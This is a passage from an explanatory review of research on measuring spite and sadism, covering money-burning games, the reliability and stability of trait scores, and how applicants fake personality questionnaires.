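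Ibanez and Saadaoui (2022), in *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, used the open version with 172 people in Montpellier, France. Each player had 100 units and could pay 10 to destroy 50 of a partner's, so the threshold for w was again −0.2. Eighteen players (10.46%) paid. Before the game, players saw pleasant, unpleasant or neutral pictures, but the type of picture did not significantly affect how many paid.

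*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies of many kinds of game, with 24,086 participants. People destroyed someone's money in about 30% of the cases where they could, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum amount. The rate was 60% in vendetta games, where two players take turns to steal from each other at a cost, and 14% in games that begin with a chance to cooperate and then allow rounds of punishment and counter-punishment.

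In the 51 money-burning and joy-of-destruction studies, players destroyed money less often when they had to pay to do so, and more often when they would meet their partner only once. Rates were also higher online and in field experiments than in laboratories. Karakostas and colleagues found no sign that journals favor studies with high rates of destruction. The variation in rates shows that whether a player destroys money depends heavily on the game as well as the player.

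### Raising the price for the winner

In most burning games, players make a single choice, often between destroying a fixed sum and doing nothing. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, set out to compare how much harm people do with how much they could do. They had 48 students in the Netherlands each take part in 16 three-bidder auctions.

The students bid for an imaginary item that the experimenters would buy back at a price set separately for each student. Before bidding, they learned this price and a fixed price at which losing bidders could buy an identical item later. All three submitted a first bid, learned the highest first bid but not the second highest, and then submitted a final bid, which could not be lower than their first. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest final bid.

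Suppose the first bids are 100 from Priya, 60 from Jonas and 40 from Cora, and the fixed price is 80. If nobody changes their bid, Priya wins and pays 60. Jonas has no reason to outbid her, since he can buy the same thing for 80. But if he raises his bid to 99, he still loses the auction and can still buy at 80, while Priya has to pay 99. Kimbrough and Reiss scored spitefulness as

(final bid − first bid) / (highest first bid − 1 − first bid)

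Jonas scores 1 (39 / 39) if he bids 99 and .26 (10 / 39) if he bids 70. The score measures harm imperfectly. If Cora raises her bid from 40 to 50, she scores .17, but Priya still pays 60.

Students made 383 of their 768 final bids without trying to win. Nearly 70% of the scores for these bids were exactly 0 (no harm) or 1 (as much harm as possible). Most of these students were fairly consistent from one auction to the next.

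Because the harm was free, the simple model predicts that anyone with a negative w, even −0.01, will do as much of it as possible. The high share of maximum scores therefore doesn't mean that those students were extremely spiteful. The auction separates people who want others to lose from people who don't, but it doesn't measure how strong that wish is. Free harm also falls outside the strict definition of spite.

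Kimbrough and Reiss ruled out several other explanations. The students couldn't be taking revenge, because they never learned whether anyone had raised the price against them. Careless bids would have been spread across the whole range, but the bids piled up at the two ends. The final bids also didn't simply follow what the item was worth to the student or the fixed price. However, average spitefulness rose over the 16 auctions, perhaps because some students only gradually realized that they could raise the winner's price, or because they grew bored.

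Karakostas and colleagues excluded auctions of this general type from their analysis because people overbid for many reasons, including the mistaken belief that a higher bid improves their chances at little cost. Announcing the highest first bid removes much of this problem, since a student who understands the rules knows that 99 can't beat 100.

### Envy, unfairness and expected attack

In these games, a person who hates being worse off than others can look spiteful. In a standard model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, such a player loses α units of utility for every dollar by which the other player is ahead. Paying c to destroy h narrows the gap by h − c, so if the other player stays ahead, she will pay when

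α > c / (h − c)

If destroying 5 costs her 1, she will do it only if her α is above .25. But she would not pay to hurt someone who has the same amount as her or less, because that would create or widen a gap in her favor, which she also dislikes. A spiteful player would still pay, so researchers can distinguish the two motives by giving both players the same amount or by giving the potential destroyer more.

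People can still feel that someone has gained unfairly when the amounts are equal. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested this with 491 people in the United Kingdom. The potential victims had earned a bonus of 100 tokens (£1) by counting small pictures in a grid. Some had done all the counting themselves, while others had got answers from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Participants had 40 tokens, and each one they spent destroyed five of a victim's.

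On average, participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of people who had no access to the model, and 36% of the bonus of people who had used it for all five tasks. The price, the bonus and the participants were the same, so the difference reflects how participants judged the victims' conduct. A single fixed w can't describe this behavior. Even the 10% can't be attributed to spite alone, because a participant with 40 tokens may have envied someone with 100.

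The expectation of being attacked is harder to remove as a motive, because in most joy-of-destruction games both players can destroy each other's money. In Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 56.3% of players who destroyed money in the hidden version expected their partner to do the same, compared with 85.7% in the open version. Ibanez and Saadaoui found that players were about five percentage points more likely to destroy money for each additional person in ten they expected to do so. On average, players expected 23% of others to destroy money, more than twice the actual rate.

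Ibanez and Saadaoui asked players what they expected of others only after the players had chosen. Those who chose to destroy may have exaggerated the threat from others to excuse themselves, or assumed that others were like them. The researchers paid for accurate guesses, which gave players a reason not to exaggerate but would not correct an honest mistake about others.

Destroying a partner's money in a single simultaneous round gives no protection, so expecting an attack gives a player no reason to destroy except advance revenge. A first-strike game does offer protection, because a player can pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and remove the partner's ability to strike back. Results from these games suggest that fear can make ordinary people very destructive. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, the destruction rate was 77.8% when both players could strike and zero when only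 one could. In another, about half of the players struck when both could, and 4% when only one could.

The simplest way to rule out expected attack as a motive is a one-sided game, in which the other player can do nothing. Zizzo (2000), in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, did something similar in one experiment by carrying out only one randomly chosen player's decisions. Jeon and Mago report that in a later version players burned less and paid more attention to the price. In two other one-sided experiments, the destruction rates were 11% and 15.5%. Expected attack can't explain these players' choices, although boredom or confusion might.

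### One game in three parts

Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, combined several of these design changes. They gave 300 students in the Czech Republic three tasks, in varying order. One was the ordinary game, in which two players with 60 crowns each (about €2.30) could burn 30 of the other's crowns for free. In another, each student had a new partner and decided whether to burn if that partner had burned in the ordinary game, and whether to burn if the partner had not. In the remaining task, the student had 30 crowns and could burn half of the 60 held by someone who had no decision to make.

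The two conditional decisions and the choice about the inactive partner separate four types of player.

| Type | Partner had burned | Partner had not burned | Richer, inactive partner | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Spares | Spares | Spares | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Burns | Spares | Spares | 45.0% |
| Inequality-averse | Burns | Spares | Burns | 6.0% |
| Spiteful | Burns | Burns | Burns | 1.7% |

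The other 2% made inconsistent choices. Only five of the 300 students fit the spiteful type, even though burning was free, so any negative w should have been enough to make a student burn. The spiteful type also includes people who just want to finish ahead, since they too would burn every time.

In the ordinary game, 26 students burned their partner's money. Five of them were spiteful and 15 were reciprocal. Labeling every burner spiteful would therefore have been wrong about four times out of five, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge a person by a single burning decision.

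Staněk and colleagues also found no significant difference between the open and hidden versions of the game, although their sample gave them a 93% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Abbink and Herrmann found. Earlier researchers had taken that gap as evidence of a hidden taste for nastiness, so the failed replication weakens the evidence for such a taste.

The share of reciprocal students may be too high. Asking people what they would do in each possible situation tends to increase destruction, according to the analysis by Karakostas and colleagues, and some students may have said they would burn a burner's money only because they were asked. The estimate for spite is a bigger problem for the standard interpretation of these games, although it comes from one sample of students, most of whom studied economics or business.

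### Confusion and the wish to do something

When few people destroy money, a little confusion can explain much of the result. If 10% of players misunderstand the rules and choose at random whether to destroy money, they produce a destruction rate of 5% without any spite, about half the rate in the Montpellier experiment. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing whether players understand the rules, charging for destruction and checking whether each person's choices are consistent. Niszczota and Grützner's participants answered 75% of the comprehension questions correctly on average, so some may have burned money by mistake. In the Czech experiment, the low rate of inconsistent choices suggests that confusion was rare.

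Players may also destroy money because they have nothing else to do. Karakostas and colleagues acknowledge that a wish to do something could explain some destruction in the simplest games. This fits the earlier finding that boredom made people more willing to destroy other participants' money. Jeon and Mago describe a 2022 experiment by Müller and colleagues in which a parallel activity significantly reduced destruction, and presenting the money as common property reduced it to almost zero.

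Another solution is to let players help as well as harm. If they can only destroy money or do nothing, the researcher can't see how many would have preferred to be generous. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024), participants could behave spitefully, neutrally or altruistically. They leaned toward altruism, but were less altruistic if they had heard that most other players or the highest earner had chosen spite.

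Staněk's students played a different game before they had a chance to burn money, so burning was not the only thing they could do that day. This might help explain why so few of them were spiteful, compared with the 11% and 15.5% who destroyed money in one-sided games, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Do spitefulness scores predict destruction?

Gordon and Birney (2024), in *Self-reported spite predicts spiteful behavior in an online crowd-sourced sample*, had 113 people in the United Kingdom play a joy-of-destruction game and then fill in the Spitefulness Scale. People with higher scores were more likely to spend something on destroying others' resources, and among those who did, higher scorers tended to spend more.

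This is encouraging because partners in this kind of game are normally strangers, so the scores seem to reflect more than the grudges that many of the scale's items describe. However, the second result probably rests on few people, since at destruction rates between 10% and 30%, only about 11 to 34 of the 113 would have destroyed anything.

Another weakness is that people play the game before they fill in the scale. Someone who has just paid to hurt a stranger may agree with spiteful statements to seem consistent, or because the game has brought such thoughts to mind. Giving people the scale several weeks before the game would avoid this.

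The link between scale scores and destroying money might also be partly due to fear of attack. High scorers tend to see themselves as victims of injustice, so they may be quicker to expect a partner to destroy their money. If so, they could destroy more in a game where both players can do it, without wanting to hurt anyone who means them no harm. A game in which only one player can destroy money would show whether that player's score still predicts destruction when the partner can't attack.

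Spitefulness also predicts harm that many people would approve of. In *Individual differences in spite predict costly third‐party punishment*, Martínez and Maner report four studies in which people could pay to punish someone for treating another person selfishly. People with higher spite scores were more willing to pay. They may care about fairness, or they may welcome a socially acceptable excuse to hurt someone. Researchers could test this by giving the same people a chance to pay to harm someone who had behaved generously.

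Other personality scales are less suitable. Ibanez and Saadaoui used Machiavellianism as a stand-in for spite and found that a one-point increase on a five-point scale raised the chance of destroying money by about nine percentage points. But a purely calculating player would have kept the 10 units. Jeon and Mago describe the evidence on personality and destruction as mixed.

### Small stakes and anonymous partners

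The sums in these games are small. In the Montpellier experiment, destroying €7.50 cost €1.50, and the researchers paid out only one of three tasks. In the auction experiment, they paid each student for two of the 16 auctions, at one euro per 100 units. Jonas's extra 39 units would therefore have cost Priya less than five cents on average. Someone who would never consider doing a person serious harm might do this as a prank.

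People seem to destroy slightly less when the money is real than when it is hypothetical. Jeon and Mago report that Masclet and Rebière found this effect, and that people responded to prices and inequality in much the same way in both cases. But comparing hypothetical sums with small real ones can't show what people would do with large ones. Under the simple model, a person with a w of −0.25 would pay £20,000 to destroy £100,000 as readily as 20 pence to destroy £1, but none of these games comes close to testing that prediction.

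Pairing players with anonymous partners helps to isolate spite because it rules out old grudges. But spiteful people may direct most of their malice at people they know or groups they dislike, which a game with a stranger would miss. In Mill and Morgan's (2020) study of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton supporters, players destroyed significantly more of a partner's wealth if the partner supported the other candidate. The effect came mainly from Clinton voters.

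In *A behavioral measure for spite*, Romanowich, Wilson and colleagues had participants repeatedly choose whether to accept a smaller hypothetical reward so that someone they disliked would lose money. The researchers varied the size of the loss and how socially distant the disliked person was. In the first experiment, more than half of the participants made at least one spiteful choice. Participants generally made fewer spiteful choices as social distance increased, with the rate falling steeply at first and then leveling off.

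The simple model predicts that people with a negative w will pay more readily when the victim would lose more. This didn't happen in the first experiment, and in the second, which had older participants, it appeared only as a weak overall trend. Some people may get satisfaction from the act of hurting someone and care less about how much the victim loses. Jeon and Mago's formula includes this satisfaction, but the simple model doesn't.

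In the second experiment, spiteful choices were also related to scores on the Spitefulness Scale. This is weaker evidence than the link with destruction in Gordon and Birney's game, because both the scale and the task involve imagined harm to disliked people. A stronger test would let people pay real money to harm someone they know and dislike, but it would almost certainly worsen a real conflict.

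## How stable the scores are

Nearly all the studies so far tested each person once, so they can't show whether a high scorer would score high again. Stability covers three questions: whether a score repeats over a few weeks, whether people keep their rank over years, and whether the average rises or falls with age. The answers can differ. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports that students' average agreeableness, a general tendency to be kind and cooperative, rose by .72 standard deviations over six years. Their first and last scores correlated at only .50, so many students also changed rank.

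### Over a few weeks

The best short-term figures are for D, the general disposition thought to underlie the dark traits. Moshagen and colleagues gave the 70-item questionnaire to 130 online workers and retested 77 of them about five weeks later. The two sets of scores correlated at .95, and the correlations for the 35-item and 16-item versions were .93 and .90. These figures are almost as high as the alphas from larger samples (.97, .95 and .91), so people's levels of D seem to have hardly changed in five weeks. But 41% of the workers dropped out, and those who return for a second survey may be the ones who answer most carefully.

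Retest figures for the sadism scales are hard to find, as are short-term ones for the Spitefulness Scale. *Screening for Dark Personalities* reports only internal consistency for the SD4. Buckels, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, had students take the SD4 in a September survey and again in the laboratory three to six months later. They used the first scores only to recruit extra students from the top and bottom fifths, and didn't report how the two sets of scores correlated. Large enough retest studies were also lacking for the Dark Triad, so Dragostinov and Mõttus (2023), in *Test-Retest Reliability and Construct Validity of the Brief Dark Triad Measurements*, ran a 12-day retest of two widely used questionnaires, but neither measures sadism.

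Sadism scores may not repeat as well as D scores do, because most people score near the minimum on sadism scales and a correlation depends on how much people differ. If nearly everyone scores between 10 and 12 on a scale that runs to 50, changing one answer by a point can move someone past half the group. The retest correlation could then be low even if the few high scorers kept the same scores. For screening, it would be more useful to know how many high scorers score high again than to know the correlation.

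### Over several years

The main long-term evidence on sadism and spitefulness comes from a German online panel. In 2014, 1,261 adults aged 18 to 65 completed questionnaires that included the SSIS and the Spitefulness Scale, and 470 of them did so again almost four years later. Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021) used these data in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility* to test how well D in 2014 predicted each trait in 2018. They left each trait's own items out of D when predicting that trait, to avoid correlating a questionnaire with itself.

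D correlated .76 with psychopathy measured four years later, .68 with Machiavellianism, .66 with spitefulness and .53 with sadism. These are latent correlations, so raw scores would correlate less strongly. They also compare D with a different trait, so they are not retest correlations. The lower figure for sadism could mean that sadism is less stable than spitefulness, or just that it is less closely related to D.

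Moshagen and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that people largely kept their rank on D over four years, and that D often predicted later scores on a trait about as well as earlier scores on the same trait did. This suggests that some dark traits have four-year correlations fairly close to those above, but it doesn't give a figure for sadism or spitefulness.

Almost two-thirds of the panel dropped out before 2018. Horsten and colleagues kept the dropouts' 2014 answers in the analysis, using a statistical method that assumes the available data account for any important differences between people who left and people who stayed. The estimates could be wrong if people who had become more spiteful were more likely to ignore the second invitation.

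Ordinary personality traits offer a benchmark. Among the medical students, five broad traits had an average correlation of .68 between years 1 and 3, .69 between years 3 and 6, and .56 over the whole period. With three sittings, researchers can roughly separate random error from real change. If the test is equally reliable each time, and change in one period doesn't carry over into the next,

reliability = r₁₃ × r₃₆ / r₁₆

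where r₁₃ is the correlation between years 1 and 3, and so on. This gives .68 × .69 / .56, or about .83. Dividing the six-year correlation by .83 gives about .68, an estimate of how closely the traits themselves, without the random error, correlated over six years. Nobody can do this calculation for sadism with only the two sittings of the German panel.

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .56 means that only about 36% of the people in the top tenth at the first sitting will be in the top tenth at the second. With a correlation of .90, as found for the short D questionnaire over five weeks, the share would be about 69%. High scorers will also tend to look as if they have improved, partly because some high scores were high by chance. People who score two standard deviations above average at the first sitting will average only 1.1 above it at the second (2 × .56).

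### With age

Marcus and colleagues found that older people tend to score lower on spitefulness. *Screening for Dark Personalities* cites several studies in which malevolent behavior also declined with age. In its own online sample, the typical correlation between the dark traits was .45 overall, .35 among people under 30 and .27 among people under 25. If older people score lower on every trait, mixing age groups makes the traits look more closely related than they are. Part of the overlap between sadism and psychopathy in samples of mixed ages may therefore be due to age.

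Comparing people of different ages at one time can't show whether individuals change. A 50-year-old may score lower than a 20-year-old because people become less spiteful with age, or because the older generation was never as spiteful or is less willing to admit it. *Age & Gender Differences in Socially Aversive Personality Traits* has this limitation, even though it compared 12,501 people aged 20 to 54. Research that follows the same adults over time suggests that Machiavellianism and psychopathy decline from the early twenties to the mid-forties, while narcissism stays about the same.

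Antisocial traits increase in some groups. *Prevalence and 10-Year Stability of Personality Disorders From Adolescence to Young Adulthood* followed young people at high risk of personality disorders for ten years. Their antisocial traits rose by .57 standard deviations on average, while their narcissistic traits showed no significant change. They kept their rank within the group moderately well on antisocial traits but poorly on narcissistic ones. Results from high-risk teenagers may not apply to ambitious adults, but they are a reason not to assume that a worrying score at 18 will fall.

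### Why behavioral tasks rank people poorly

A laboratory task can show beyond doubt that people in general react to something and still be bad at showing who reacts most. Reliability depends on how much people truly differ:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose a noise game raises players' average blast by 3 points after an insult. The true increase varies little between players, with a standard deviation of .5, while the random error in each player's measured increase has a standard deviation of 1. The reliability is then .25 / (.25 + 1), or .20, meaning that only 20% of the variance in measured increases reflects true differences between players. With 100 players, the standard error of the average increase is only about .11, so the average effect is still clear. If players reacted even more uniformly, the average effect would be easier to detect, but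 the players would be harder to rank.

In one startle experiment by Buckels and colleagues, for example, 244 students saw pictures while sudden bursts of noise made them blink. On average, they blinked harder when the pictures were unpleasant, by about .22 on a logarithmic scale, which is more than five times the standard error. But the increases had a standard deviation of about .60, so if they followed a bell curve, roughly 36% of the students showed no increase or a decrease. Some of those students may truly differ from the rest, but others may have scored low by chance, since each score came from only 16 noise bursts.

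Scores that subtract one condition from another are especially fragile. If two averages have the same spread, the reliability of the difference between them is

(R − r) / (1 − r)

where R is the average reliability of the two and r is the correlation between them. If a player's blasts before and after provocation each have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .70, the difference between them has a reliability of only .33. Subtraction removes much of what is stable about the player and keeps the error from both averages.

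A study of sadism can avoid this by using only the blasts before provocation, but that leaves fewer rounds. In the 30-round game that Lobbestael and colleagues analyzed, players make seven choices before they hear the opponent's first blast. If all 30 rounds had a reliability of .90, seven rounds of the same quality would have about .68. Most money-burning games involve a single choice, which is like a questionnaire with one item. The students in the auction experiment made many more choices and were fairly consistent, but only within one sitting.

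The noise-blast, bug-grinding and money-burning tasks have no established retest figure. Some are hard to repeat because the deception stops working once people learn that the bugs survived or that the opponent was a computer program. Money games without deception are easier to repeat, and an obvious next step would be to have several hundred people play one twice, a month apart. Their results could easily differ between sessions, because the situation strongly affects how people behave. In the boredom experiments, for instance, a dull film made some people crueler.

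### The ceiling on correlations

Low reliability limits how well any questionnaire can appear to predict behavior. An observed score is a true score plus random error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add to the spread of the observed scores without making the two measures agree more. This gives

observed r = true r × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two reliabilities. A true correlation can't be higher than 1, so apart from chance, the observed correlation can't exceed √(R₁ × R₂). With a questionnaire reliability of .8 and a task reliability of .4, the ceiling is √.32, or about .57, even if the trait completely determines the behavior. An observed correlation of .20 would then correspond to a true correlation of about .35.

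The answer format alone can lower the highest correlation a questionnaire can have with behavior. Buckels and colleagues obtained an alpha of .88 for the SSIS when one group of students answered on a five-point scale, but only .58 when another group answered "like me" or "unlike me". With a perfectly reliable measure of behavior, the highest possible correlation would be .94 for the five-point version and .76 for the two-option version.

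The formula can also help identify results that look too good. In the 2013 noise experiment, sadism correlated .57 with the strength of free blasts. If the sadism items had a reliability of .61, the published alpha, then even with a perfect true correlation the blasts would need a reliability of at least .57² / .61, or .53. With a more realistic true correlation of .70, they would need a reliability above 1, which is impossible. Chance probably inflated the .57, which came from only 32 students. A student's mood that day could also have affected both measures, so that their errors were not independent.

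Unreliability doesn't explain every weak result. Horsten and colleagues had 313 German adults complete the D questionnaires and then, about three weeks later, make nine choices about dividing real money with a stranger. In each, participants could reduce the stranger's payment, usually by giving up some of their own. D correlated only .13 with spiteful choices. This was a latent correlation, which already corrects for inconsistency among the nine choices. Either D has little to do with this kind of spite, or people's choices vary from day to day, which a single session can't detect.

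Moshagen and colleagues had found a correlation of .22 with a similar task that people did right after the questionnaire. The three-week gap may have weakened the correlation, but samples of this size could differ that much by chance.

Correcting for unreliability helps a researcher estimate how strongly a trait and a behavior are related, but it doesn't make any one person's score more accurate.

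### After a person gains power

The five-week figures for D come from online workers, the four-year figures from a paid online panel, and the six-year benchmark from medical students. None of the figures above come from people in power. Williams, Martin-Raugh and Lentini (2022), in *Longitudinal Stability and Change of the Dark Triad*, called for research that follows people in workplaces and communities as well as in higher education.

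Maier, Oschatz and colleagues (2024) gave a questionnaire on aversive traits, designed for politicians, to 106 candidates in the 2021 Berlin state election and again when the city repeated the election in 2023. The candidates were closer to officeholders than the usual student samples are, and older, with an average age of about 47 at the start. But running for office isn't the same as holding it, and the study was designed to test the questionnaire's reliability rather than the effects of power.

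Researchers could test whether power changes people by measuring candidates before an election and again afterward, then comparing those who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. The two groups should be similar at first, so a later difference would probably be due to holding office. A sample of 106 would be too small, because even if half won, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about .54 standard deviations or larger.

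Power could also change what people do without changing their scores. In the simple model of the money games, a spiteful person does harm only when the cost to them (c) is small enough relative to the damage (h), so that w < −c / h. Suppose Nadia has a w of −0.1. As a junior employee, she could sabotage a rival's $5,000 bonus, but the damage to her reputation would cost her the equivalent of $1,000. The threshold is −0.2, so she doesn't do it. As chief executive, she would lose only the equivalent of $100, which moves the threshold to −0.02, so she does it. Her colleagues might conclude that power had made her spiteful, but a perfectly reliable questionnaire would have given her the same score before and after her promotion.

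## Faked and careless answers

Job applicants have a reason to hide a taste for cruelty, and this "faking good" makes their scores on dark traits too low. Careless responding usually makes scores too high, because a person who ticks boxes without reading agrees with cruel statements far more often than a typical honest person does. Faking is the bigger problem when the result has consequences for the person answering, while carelessness is the bigger problem in anonymous online surveys, where the result has none.

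### How far faking moves scores

Researchers study faking in three main ways. They ask volunteers to answer as an ideal job applicant would and compare the results with honest answers. They compare real applicants with people who are not applying. Or they test the same people twice, once when nothing depends on the result and once during a real selection. Most of this research concerns general personality tests, especially those measuring the Big Five traits: emotional stability, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

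Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, collect earlier results for ordinary questionnaires, on which people rate one statement at a time. Averaged over the five traits, groups told to fake scored about .60 standard deviations higher than honest groups, which shows how much people can raise their scores when asked. Real job applicants scored only about .27 higher than non-applicants. This difference is closer to how much people fake in practice, but it also includes any real differences between people who apply for a job and people who don't.

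Testing the same people twice removes those differences. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, studied 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria. The applicants first answered a voluntary survey that had no effect on their admission, and later answered the same items during the admission exam. Their average emotional stability rose from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale. The effect size was .92, meaning that the average rise was .92 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. The other four traits rose much less, with effect sizes from .19 for agreeableness to .33 for openness.

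However, the applicants mostly kept the same rank order. The published averages and spreads imply that the two sets of emotional stability scores correlated at about .65. Dividing by √(.71 × .72) to correct for the unreliability of both gives .91, so most applicants seem to have exaggerated by similar amounts. This does little harm if a university admits the highest scorers, but if it uses a cut-off based on honest volunteers, many applicants will pass who should not.

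Faking distorts the ranking when only some people do it. Suppose 20% of applicants raise their scores by one standard deviation and the rest answer honestly. If true scores follow the same bell curve in both groups, the fakers will make up about 55% of the top tenth.

Agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to kindness, changed least in the Austrian study, but applicants might still fake their answers about sadism. They already averaged 4.07 out of 5 on agreeableness in the voluntary survey, so they had little room to raise their scores. They may also have thought that a teacher shouldn't be too agreeable. They would have a clearer reason to hide sadism, because few employers would hesitate to choose a kind applicant over a cruel one.

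Average scores are also a poor guide to faking on a sadism scale, because nearly everyone scores close to the minimum. Suppose 95 of 100 people honestly score 1.2 on a five-point scale and the other five score 4. If those five lie and score 1.2 when a job is at stake, the average drops from 1.34 to 1.20, or about .23 standard deviations. Researchers would call this a small effect, yet the test would have missed every highly sadistic person. A study of faking on these scales therefore needs to report how the high scorers' results change.

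### Who fakes, and how well

Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The "g" in Faking*, use a simple model that treats faking as a kind of performance:

performance = opportunity × motivation × ability

Because faking depends on the product of motivation, opportunity and ability, it disappears if any of the three is zero. In an anonymous survey, people have every opportunity to lie but little motivation. In a selection procedure, most people have both, so Geiger and colleagues expect differences in faking to come mainly from ability.

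The researchers distinguish the ability to fake well from the extent of faking, which is how much someone changes their answers. An applicant who claims to be perfect in every respect has faked a lot, but not necessarily well, since few jobs call for the maximum on every trait. To measure ability, the researchers asked 210 adults to fake two questionnaires for each of three jobs. They then compared the answers with an ideal profile for each job, derived from ratings in an American database of occupations. Crystallized intelligence, or accumulated knowledge, was the best predictor of success. Reasoning and the ability to read emotions had weaker effects.

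In *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever* (2021), Geiger, Bärwaldt and Wilhelm added tasks in which people faked an illness to obtain welfare benefits. Among their 134 participants, a single general ability best explained performance on all the tasks. This ability correlated strongly with recognizing emotions in faces, but only weakly once the researchers controlled for working memory.

Hiding sadism on a questionnaire probably takes much less ability than the tasks in these studies, which were difficult because the ideal profile changes from job to job. The acceptable answer to "I enjoy tormenting people" is the same for every job, and people can find it without specialist knowledge.

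Some meta-analyses have found that personality tests predict job performance about equally well whether or not applicants fake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that intelligent people are better at both faking and the job, so a faked score still predicts performance because it partly measures intelligence. That might be enough for an employer who only wants productive staff, but it doesn't help someone testing for sadism, because a low score could come from a cruel person who is clever enough to hide it.

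It is hard to predict who will fake most. In the Austrian study, men raised their emotional stability scores more than women did, and more intelligent applicants raised their scores for both emotional stability and conscientiousness more than others did. Conscientious applicants also raised their emotional stability scores more, although Weissenbacher and colleagues had expected them to fake less. How much applicants wanted a place, and whether they thought faking would help, added almost nothing to the predictions. Together, the predictors explained no more than about 7% of the variation in faking on any trait.

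Personality may matter more to faking in interviews than on questionnaires. Buehl and Melchers (2017), in *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior*, surveyed 222 people about past interviews and put another 108 through a simulated one. Personality and attitudes toward faking were related to whether people faked, but they found no evidence that faking was more effective for people with greater cognitive ability or social skill. This result may not apply to written tests, because nobody asks follow-up questions as an interviewer can.

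People high in dark traits may be especially willing to lie. In *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad (SD4)*, Rassin, de Roos and van Dongen (2024) gave 751 people a puzzle task with a chance of winning money, and 9.9% exaggerated how well they had done. These people scored higher than the others on all four SD4 traits, including sadism. They evidently admitted to some unattractive traits on the questionnaire but lied about the puzzle, where lying could win them money. They might have lied on the questionnaire too if it had decided who got the money.

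This is the main reason to treat the same questionnaire differently in research and in selection. Clare_Diane, who has worked on surveys of malevolent traits, writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that tests people can game are suitable for anonymous research but "(worse than) useless" for screening. If four of ten highly sadistic applicants answer frankly and six lie, the test rejects the four and passes the six. That could be worse than not testing anyone, because the employer may then trust those six more.

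### Lie scales

A lie scale is a set of questions about small faults that almost everyone has. For example, an item might read "I have never been irritable with a member of my family." Someone who claims to have none of these faults gets a high lie score, and the tester may discard or adjust that person's other answers.

Using a lie scale to detect faking assumes that people who lie about small faults are the same people who lie about large ones. A sadistic applicant might admit to losing his temper but deny enjoying cruelty, while a scrupulous applicant might truthfully deny most of the small faults. A high lie score may also reflect a general wish for approval, which some people have even when nothing is at stake.

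Weissenbacher and colleagues cite one study in which men faked more than women, and another in which women scored higher on impression management, the tendency to present oneself favorably. If both findings are right, researchers who use an impression management scale to detect faking could suspect women of faking more when men do. Geiger and colleagues concluded in 2018 that no fail-safe method existed for detecting faking on questionnaires.

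### Forced choices

Forced-choice tests are designed to prevent faking rather than detect it. Test takers see statements that are about equally flattering, such as "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm under pressure", and pick the one that describes them better. They can't claim both virtues, so in theory they have less to gain from lying.

The simplest way to score these choices is to count how often a person picks each trait. Suppose a test has ten pairs, each with one statement about kindness and one about diligence. Ivo chooses kindness seven times, so he scores 7 for kindness and 3 for diligence. He may be kind and fairly hard-working, or rather unkind and extremely lazy. Everyone's two scores add up to 10, so the test can show which trait is stronger in Ivo but not whether he is kinder than someone else. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. In quasi-ipsative tests, a higher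 score on one trait doesn't always lower another, so testers can compare people.

Martínez and Salgado combined 82 samples, totaling 106,266 people, to see how well forced-choice tests resist faking. The table compares ordinary questionnaires with quasi-ipsative forced-choice tests. Each figure is the difference in scores, measured in standard deviations, between people with a reason to fake and people without one.

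| Trait | Told to fake, ordinary test | Told to fake, forced choice | Real applicants, ordinary test | Real applicants, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | .64 | .30 | .34 | .05 |
| Extraversion | .63 | .07 | .14 | −.09 |
| Openness | .65 | .11 | .31 | −.21 |
| Agreeableness | .48 | .16 | .17 | .05 |
| Conscientiousness | .60 | .53 | .37 | .35 |

The average shift in the experiments falls from .60 to .23, and among real applicants from .27 to .03. Martínez and Salgado conclude that forced-choice tests resist faking, but the format hardly helps with conscientiousness. Most employers value conscientiousness, so applicants have good reason to want to show it, and they seem to choose the conscientious statement even when the alternative is supposed to be equally attractive. The negative figure for openness may be a side effect, because choosing the conscientious statement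 means rejecting a statement about another trait.

The figures for ordinary and forced-choice tests come from different studies, so differences in the jobs or the people could explain part of the gap. The applicant figure for agreeableness comes from five samples totaling 87,627 people, and one or two very large samples probably determine it. Martínez and Salgado make a similar criticism of an earlier meta-analysis, in which more than 120,000 participants came from a single study. The supposedly honest group in that study probably believed that the test counted. If both groups were faking, the difference between them would be small even if the test was easy to fake.

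Forced choice is also hard to adapt to sadism. A statement about enjoying cruelty has to be paired with one that sounds equally bad, such as one about stealing credit from colleagues. Someone whom neither statement describes must still choose one. The choice could help show whether a nasty person is more sadistic or more scheming, but not whether someone is nasty in the first place.

Chatbots may weaken forced choice's protection against faking. The format works only if test takers can't easily tell which statement an employer would prefer, and until now they have had to rely on their own knowledge to fake well. A chatbot could supply some of that knowledge, so differences in ability would matter less. Martínez and Salgado's search for studies ended in February 2020, before such chatbots were in common use, so their estimates may be too optimistic for tests that people now take unsupervised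 at home.

### Whether cruel people know that they are cruel

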